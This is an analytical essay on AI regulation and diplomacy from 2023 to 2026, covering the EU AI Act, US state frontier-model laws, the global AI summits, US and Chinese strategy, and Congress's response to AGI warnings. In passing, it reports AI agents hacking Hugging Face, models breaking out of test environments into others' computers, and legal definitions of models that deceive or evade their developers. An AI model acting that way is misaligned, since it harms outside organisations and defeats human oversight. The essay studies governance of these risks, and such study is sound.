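| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content | Use | In force since August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Use | In force since 2 December 2026 |
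| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Use | Delayed until 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Use | Delayed until 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the dates for high-risk systems. The Act's timing is almost the reverse of the usual account of the gap. OpenAI must already answer questions about whether people could lose control of its models, while a job applicant rejected by a hiring program in Paris has to wait another year for most of the Act's protections.

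The official reason for the delay, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that the technical standards and other support companies needed were not ready. A standard for high-risk uses has to work for hospitals, banks, schools and police forces, and for the thousands of firms that supply them, but the stricter tier covers a small number of companies, most of which already had safety procedures that a code could build on. The Omnibus also added a ban on a present harm. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the delay that Europe now cares more about AGI than about hiring.

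### California's governor rejects one law and signs another

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed to be able to switch off the models they directly controlled and to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

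Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by their size rather than their use. It "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions", he wrote, as long as a large system performs them, whether or not anyone uses the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

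The objection about use is weak when the danger lies in what a model can do. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if most customers used it to write emails. The objection about small models is stronger, and it applies to any compute threshold. California's legislature acknowledged it the next year in the opening findings of SB 53, which state that smaller developers' models may need further legislation in the future.

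Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he set up a working group on frontier models. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 turned those recommendations into law that September. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, called the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

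SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, like SB 1047, applies regardless of how customers use the model, yet Newsom signed it. He may have changed his mind after reading the working group's report, but he seems to have objected more to how heavy SB 1047's duties were than to what triggered them.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets duties at two levels. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic report when it releases one, covering, for example, its intended uses, and must report serious incidents. "Large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model.

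A catastrophic risk, in this law, is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
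- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts loss of control into California law without mentioning AGI. But the definition covers only sudden disasters. If companies and governments gradually handed decisions to AI until nobody could take them back, there might never be a single incident that met the definition.

The law covers models that a company uses only internally, which Chan and colleagues thought use-based rules would miss. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

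Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

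A reporting law with this wording will not give officials much early notice, because it might miss even the best-known warning sign of 2026, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if the agents' behaviour counted both as deceiving the company and as materially increasing catastrophic risk. Its lawyers could have argued against both.

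The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's limit is 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

### How New York and Illinois changed the model

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, lawmakers replaced most of the text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law also lacks the independent audits that an earlier draft had required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

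The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in places. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs, which gives New York a permanent staff for the subject. But the Act has no section on whistleblowers.

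Illinois kept its 2020 law on video interviews and added SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk are the same in all three states:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
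| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The audit is Illinois's main addition. California also considered yearly audits but left them out of its final law. *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes audits starting in 2030, to give a new profession of AI auditors time to grow.

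Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this a safety audit of frontier models, which overstates the requirement, since a company with a weak framework could pass. But the auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company can't make payment depend on the result, so false claims about safety work should become riskier.

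Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so in practice the strictest version of each duty may apply everywhere. Congress could override all three laws.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado tried to regulate high-risk uses of AI, as SB 1047 had tried to regulate powerful models. Its 2024 act required anyone who built or used a high-risk AI system to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out yearly impact assessments. The act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts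 Scaled-Back AI Law*).

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act, which had passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public services. People must still get notice that such a tool is in use and, if the decision goes against them, a plain explanation within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). They can also correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

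These duties begin on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither the old rules nor the new ones bind anyone, more than two and a half years after Colorado passed what its supporters called the country's first comprehensive AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start again.

In the summer of 2026, Colorado had just weakened its law on discrimination, and Illinois was passing one on catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the Colorado repeal to worries about overregulation, as reflected in the federal government's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's own delay. AGI is not among the reasons it gives, so the repeal doesn't support the claim that talk of AGI displaces attention to present harms.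 California is better evidence on that claim because one governor dealt with both kinds of rule. Newsom had signed bills on present harms while rejecting SB 1047, and in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, he signed another on companion chatbots and suicide.

### The duties that lawmakers removed

Rules on uses and rules on powerful models lost much the same parts on their way through American legislatures:

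| State | What an earlier version contained | What the law now requires |
|---|---|---|
| California | Liability for harm, ability to switch models off | Published frameworks, incident reports |
| New York | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Published frameworks, incident reports |
| Colorado | Duty of care, yearly impact assessments | Notices, explanations, human review on request |

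In each case, lawmakers dropped a duty to prevent harm and kept duties to tell someone about it. The two kinds of rule had different supporters but many of the same opponents, who argued that strict duties would slow innovation. Shared opposition is a simpler explanation for these changes than competition between the two agendas, and it fits both Colorado and California.

Disclosure rules can still constrain companies. Under SB 53, the attorney general can enforce a company's published framework, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation. Before 2026 a company could change its safety policy quietly, but California now requires it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company can nevertheless write an undemanding framework and follow it, and these laws give no official in the three states the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.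 The EU's rules were not cut down as far, since its AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Disclosure may also survive because people can support it for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that the near-term and long-term camps cooperate through "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law. People who disagree about principles can still agree on a particular measure and leave the argument about principles for later. For example, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Stix and Maas think the method suits urgent practical problems when the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon. Their examples for AI were norms for publishing research, limits on military AI, action against disinformation, and protection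 from manipulation and surveillance.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection were not on their list, so the state laws are a fair test of the idea. The mix of groups that sponsored SB 53, named in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, suggests that the idea can work. They included Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, and the Secure AI Project, which concentrates on severe risks from advanced AI. The bill addressed both groups' concerns by combining reports on catastrophic risk with a plan for CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers who can't afford what the large companies have.

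In principle, both camps should want incident reports. Someone worried about chatbots that encourage suicide needs to know how often this happens, and someone worried about loss of control needs to know when a model deceives its developer. The difficulty starts with defining an incident. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally count under SB 53, because no one had lost control of the model and only one person had died. "Companies should report incidents" is the kind of vague principle Stix and Maas had warned about, because agreement on it can hide the lack of any agreement on policy.

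The EU's code of practice comes closer to a real agreement because its definition of a serious incident includes harm to mental health and violations of fundamental rights as well as attacks on infrastructure. Illinois considered something similar in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill that would have put frontier developers and large chatbot providers under one safety plan requirement and a shared system for reporting incidents. SB 315 contains only the part about frontier developers.

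Whistleblower protection passes the test more easily, because a right to speak to the authorities can cover any concern an employee has. The new protections in California and Illinois are narrower. They cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the frontier law. An engineer who found that a model was rating Black applicants lower would have to rely on older whistleblower laws. The new protections also apply only to reports made to managers or public authorities, so Jacob Coxon's public warning in September 2026 would not have qualified.

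The method fails when a measure helps one camp at the other's expense. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to switch off their models. People who fear losing control of AI see this as among the most important safeguards. But nobody can switch off a model that the public has already downloaded, so a strict version of the requirement would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. People who mainly fear that a few companies will control AI have good reason to oppose such a version. The bill's drafters tried to avoid the conflict by covering only models under the developer's direct control, which reassured supporters of open models but left out the copies that would be hardest to stop.

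A trade between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms can fail for the same reason. In February 2026 an Illinois state senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Someone who expects a catastrophe that no court could compensate for might accept those terms in return for more information. But a lawyer for people AI has already injured would be giving up what those clients need most, even if both sides agreed to set their reasons aside.

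## How summits and national strategies moved between safety, adoption and competition

While legislators in Brussels and Sacramento were writing rules for the most powerful AI models, governments were writing less about those models in their AI summit declarations. These declarations are not binding, and diplomats often word them to commit ministers to very little. But all four summits between 2023 and 2026 produced one, so readers can compare what large groups of governments were willing to sign in different years.

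### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain called the first meeting, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", partly because of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but set no limits on what companies could build.

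The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its name, and the leaders' declaration made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Even so, the ministers who met the next day went into more detail about loss of control than governments did at any other summit. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the level at which such risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China did not sign the leaders' declaration or the ministers' statement.

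The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. The final text, Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), focuses on access to AI, work, energy use and market concentration. It commends the earlier summits' work on safety but omits the risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. The US vice-president, Vance (2025), told the audience he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

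*AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit statement, but they had different objections. Vance attacked excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement did too little about national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Britain therefore stayed out partly because it found the text too weak on risk.

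India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers skills, science, energy efficiency, economic growth and access to computing. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safety". It comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley in a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

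| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Understanding and reducing frontier risks | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Sharing AI's benefits |
| Advanced-AI risk | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | Models that "evade human oversight" | Praise for earlier work on safety | "Potential security aspects" |
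| Adoption and development | Public services, help for poorer countries | Support for industry, small firms and public services | Access, work and energy use | Most of the text |
| Countries that signed | 28 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | About 60 | 90 |
| US and China | Both | US only | China only | Both |

The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as putting significant emphasis on frontier risks. That description fits Bletchley and Seoul much better than Paris.

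The New Delhi text was bound to be vague because Russia, Iran and the United States all endorsed it. But the number of signatories can't be the whole explanation, since the United States and China had both accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. The American government changed in January 2025, and each host had its own priorities. Many of the countries that joined later, such as Fiji, also have no frontier company to regulate but can benefit from cheaper computing and better training for their workers.

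A United Nations consultation suggests that governments rank these goals differently from other groups. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before holding its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only type of participant to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is one of the most direct comparisons available between officials and everyone else, but it has two limits. People and organisations chose whether to write in, so it isn't a survey of the public, and "safety" can include protecting children from chatbots as well as keeping control of advanced systems.

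The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, also gave prominence to a present harm at their June summit in France. One of their nine declarations called for a safer digital space for children. The leaders also had lunch with the heads of AI companies. Tanner and colleagues list supply chains, infrastructure and information-sharing about incidents as the other main AI subjects.

### What the renamed institutes stopped doing

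Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. The new names alone do not show that the two governments had lost interest in advanced AI, because the changes to the institutes' remits were more complicated.

When Britain set up its institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted it to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle.

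Kyle kept the concern most closely connected with AGI, telling the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Kyle, 2025). The institute was to test models from any country, including those that anyone can download, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. The subject excluded from its new remit was discrimination, a present harm. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025). If so, the new name mostly described work the institute was already doing, although Sunak had originally described its role more broadly.

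The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported. It would make voluntary agreements with companies and evaluate both American and foreign systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also gave it the job of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which could include rules about the AI risks the office was created to study.

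The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The word "demonstrable" made loss of control harder to include. A tester can show that a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to show in a laboratory that a future model would resist its operators. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, officials could reasonably have counted some failures of control as demonstrable without changing the remit.

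Testing continued under the new name. CAISI kept the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let it examine models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply versions with some or all of their safeguards removed, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. The agreements are voluntary, however.

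### An American plan without AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government-funded "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The government would give leading AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and the same kind of priority for supplies that important weapons programmes get. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued against this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warned that China would see such a project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it.

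The Trump administration did not adopt the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan begins by describing a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and its more than 90 recommendations deal mostly with removing regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and exporting American AI. It identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations as a bottleneck. In November 2025 the president ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI.

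*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), praised the Action Plan for leaving out AGI. It called the term arbitrary and argued that policy should focus on careful deployment and adoption. By August, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected a larger advance, officials were going further. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

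One disappointing model was weak evidence for such a confident conclusion, and forecasters who pushed back their predicted dates in 2025 moved them earlier again in 2026. The think tank's interests also changed with events. About a year after its commentary, two other researchers there published *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, about the Hugging Face incident.

The Action Plan addresses some of the problems that worry people who expect AGI, though it doesn't use the term in those passages. It recommends research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems that nobody understands. It also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

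### China's targets for using AI

China's program for spreading the use of AI is called AI Plus. Premier Li Qiang introduced the name in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan set targets for new devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is unclear how officials would measure this rate, but the targets show how strongly the government cares about getting AI widely used.

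The policy has encouraged the popular view that America is chasing AGI while China puts existing AI to work. Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu argued a version of this in the *New York Times* in August 2025, and worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman machines would leave the United States behind in practical uses.

The contrast is usually between American companies and the Chinese government. The difference between the two governments is much smaller, since the American Action Plan also promotes adoption and does not mention AGI. At the Geneva dialogue, the American representative, Katie Strickland, also emphasised adoption and economic growth. Companies in the two countries have similar ambitions too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond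 AGI at superintelligence.

The aims of China's leaders are harder to determine. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing adopted measures to promote it the following month. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Liang to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, so the leadership at least values a company that says it is pursuing AGI. None of this shows that China has a state programme to build AGI, though a secret programme would leave little public evidence.

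China's emphasis on adoption could also reflect its limited computing power. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A government with a fifth of its rival's capacity has good reason to get the most out of existing models, whatever it thinks about AGI. China's priorities might change if more chips became available.

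Chinese officials emphasize adoption, but they also consider loss of control. In September 2024, a national standards committee included AI escaping human control among the risks in its safety framework, and it expanded on the subject a year later. The popular contrast between the United States and China holds mostly for resources and methods. American companies have far more computing power for developing frontier models, and China's government sets numerical targets for using AI.

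### How a race changes the calculation

Officials who believe AGI is coming can decide to hurry towards it even if they think people might lose control of it. Suppose American officials rate losing control as a loss of 100 and a Chinese lead in AGI as a loss of 50. They think hurrying would raise the chance of losing control from 2% to 5%, which adds 3 to the expected loss. But they think it would also cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 40% to 20%, which subtracts 10, so on these invented numbers they should hurry.

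If they rated a Chinese lead as a loss of only 10, hurrying would still add 3 to their expected loss but subtract only 2, so they should slow down. The decision depends heavily on how bad they think it would be to lose the race, and an official can accept every estimate of the danger from AI and still choose to hurry.

Chinese officials can do the same calculation. If both countries hurry by the same amount, neither is more likely to lead, but both accept a higher risk of losing control. An agreement to slow down would leave both better off, provided each could check that the other was complying. Supporters of racing reasonably reply that a careless Chinese laboratory could also lose control of its system, so an American lead would make everyone safer if American companies are more careful. That depends on whether they stay careful while racing.

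A race also gives existing government departments work to do, because trade officials can restrict chip exports and diplomats can recruit partners. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement saying they wanted an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation for our mutual prosperity" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). A month later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If each side offers access to technology, countries choosing between them have little reason to ask for tighter control of frontier models.

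Some critics think AGI should not be part of security policy. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), who studies cybersecurity and international relations, argues that AI companies benefit from promising superintelligence, and that defence contractors and officials benefit in much the same way from warning that China or Russia might build it first. Lindsay thinks these claims distract from practical military problems, such as a commander trusting an automated system too much or starting a war in the mistaken belief that AI will win it quickly.

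Those problems deserve attention whether or not AGI is near. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, which is much harder to defend given the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. But Lindsay's point about incentives doesn't depend on that estimate, since people can exaggerate a real danger for their own benefit.

### Superintelligence at the United Nations

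By September 2026 the subject had reached the UN General Assembly, the largest diplomatic meeting of the year. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributed the attention to incidents in which people lost control of AI and to warnings from company insiders. On 21 September, the day before leaders began speaking, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face hack and warned that safeguards were "unravelling". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reported that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared on the same day that AI must stay under human control. Neither Finland nor Norway has a company that builds frontier models, so they had less to lose from strict rules than the United States or China.

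António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI and said that killer robots "must have no place in our future". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted the leading countries to share information about new safety risks. Within an hour, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", but promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

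Trump then proposed that everyone stop calling the technology artificial intelligence and call it "super intelligence". He meant this as a grander name for AI in general, including the AI people already use. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that he compared the people who warn about the technology to those who warn about climate change. Yet anyone counting how often heads of state mention superintelligence would record his speech as a major advance in official attention to AGI.

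Other leaders did not divide neatly between safety and growth. Emmanuel Macron of France spoke about protecting children. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down" and preferred cooperation. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told business leaders he wanted one set of global standards that would reduce AI's risks and "unlock" its potential. The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann complained to Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into "a nonissue". Hoffmann said the useful debate was about which mechanisms keep powerful systems under control.

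The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. According to Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were closer to what ministers had discussed in Seoul than to anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. Aguirre wanted governments to go much further by licensing AI companies and halting work on AI that improves itself.

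### Competitiveness in Dublin

European leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, about seven weeks after the UN speeches. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), their main concern was keeping up with other powers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion.

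Computing centres serve both agendas, since a hospital can run diagnostic software in one and a company can train a frontier model in another. Sovereignty is also partly about control, but it concerns whether Europeans or foreign companies control the technology rather than whether anyone does. The leaders in Dublin may have felt less need to discuss loss of control because the EU had already legislated on it, and the AI Office kept its powers regardless of what they discussed.

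## What Washington did when AGI warnings filled the news in 2026

President Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. By then, members of Congress had already spent two weeks discussing how to control it at home. Attention to AGI had risen within days, while the president and the party running Congress stayed the same, so a change of government can't explain what Washington did in those first weeks. It may explain much of what came after the November elections.

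### The summer before the warnings

The federal government had already begun intervening in the release of frontier models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

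The government had kept two models off the market for 19 days without any new law. State laws on frontier models don't provide that power. The episode loosely fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that a government short of other tools may turn to sudden restrictions on a few companies. It also left companies unsure what makes a model too dangerous, which a statute would normally define in advance. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

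That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking him to schedule public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They complained that Anthropic had taken months to notice what its models had done, and warned that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". They also warned that AI could displace millions of workers.

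### One resignation and dozens of members

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

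Some of his former colleagues agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Both men were giving personal judgements, and neither was describing an existing model.

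Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by Friday. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI. In January, the online count had put the number of members who took AGI seriously at only about 20. The two numbers measure different things, since a member can demand action after a frightening week without having a settled view of AGI. Still, far more members were now willing to talk about the subject in public.

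They had plenty of proposals to choose from:

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Older than Coxon's warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers build in an off switch that people control | Yes |
| Evaluation bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Yes |
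| Frontier Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Regulate AI comprehensively | Yes |
| Catastrophic-risk bill | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require reasonable precautions and allow government testing | Probably |
| Pause bill | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced that week |
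| Select committee | Ruben Gallego and Ted Lieu (Democrats) | Give AI a special panel in Congress | Unclear |

The pause bill was the clearest response to the warnings. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Sanders promised it while agreeing with Coxon. Work on the catastrophic-risk bill probably began before Coxon resigned. Two days after his post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week, and senators from two parties rarely write a bill in two days.

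That bill was also the most important, because Thune was the Senate majority leader and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle it. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release.

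This would have gone well beyond the state laws, whose drafters had removed similar duties, but it would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the risks. On 16 September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose any such exchange of strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The letter, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

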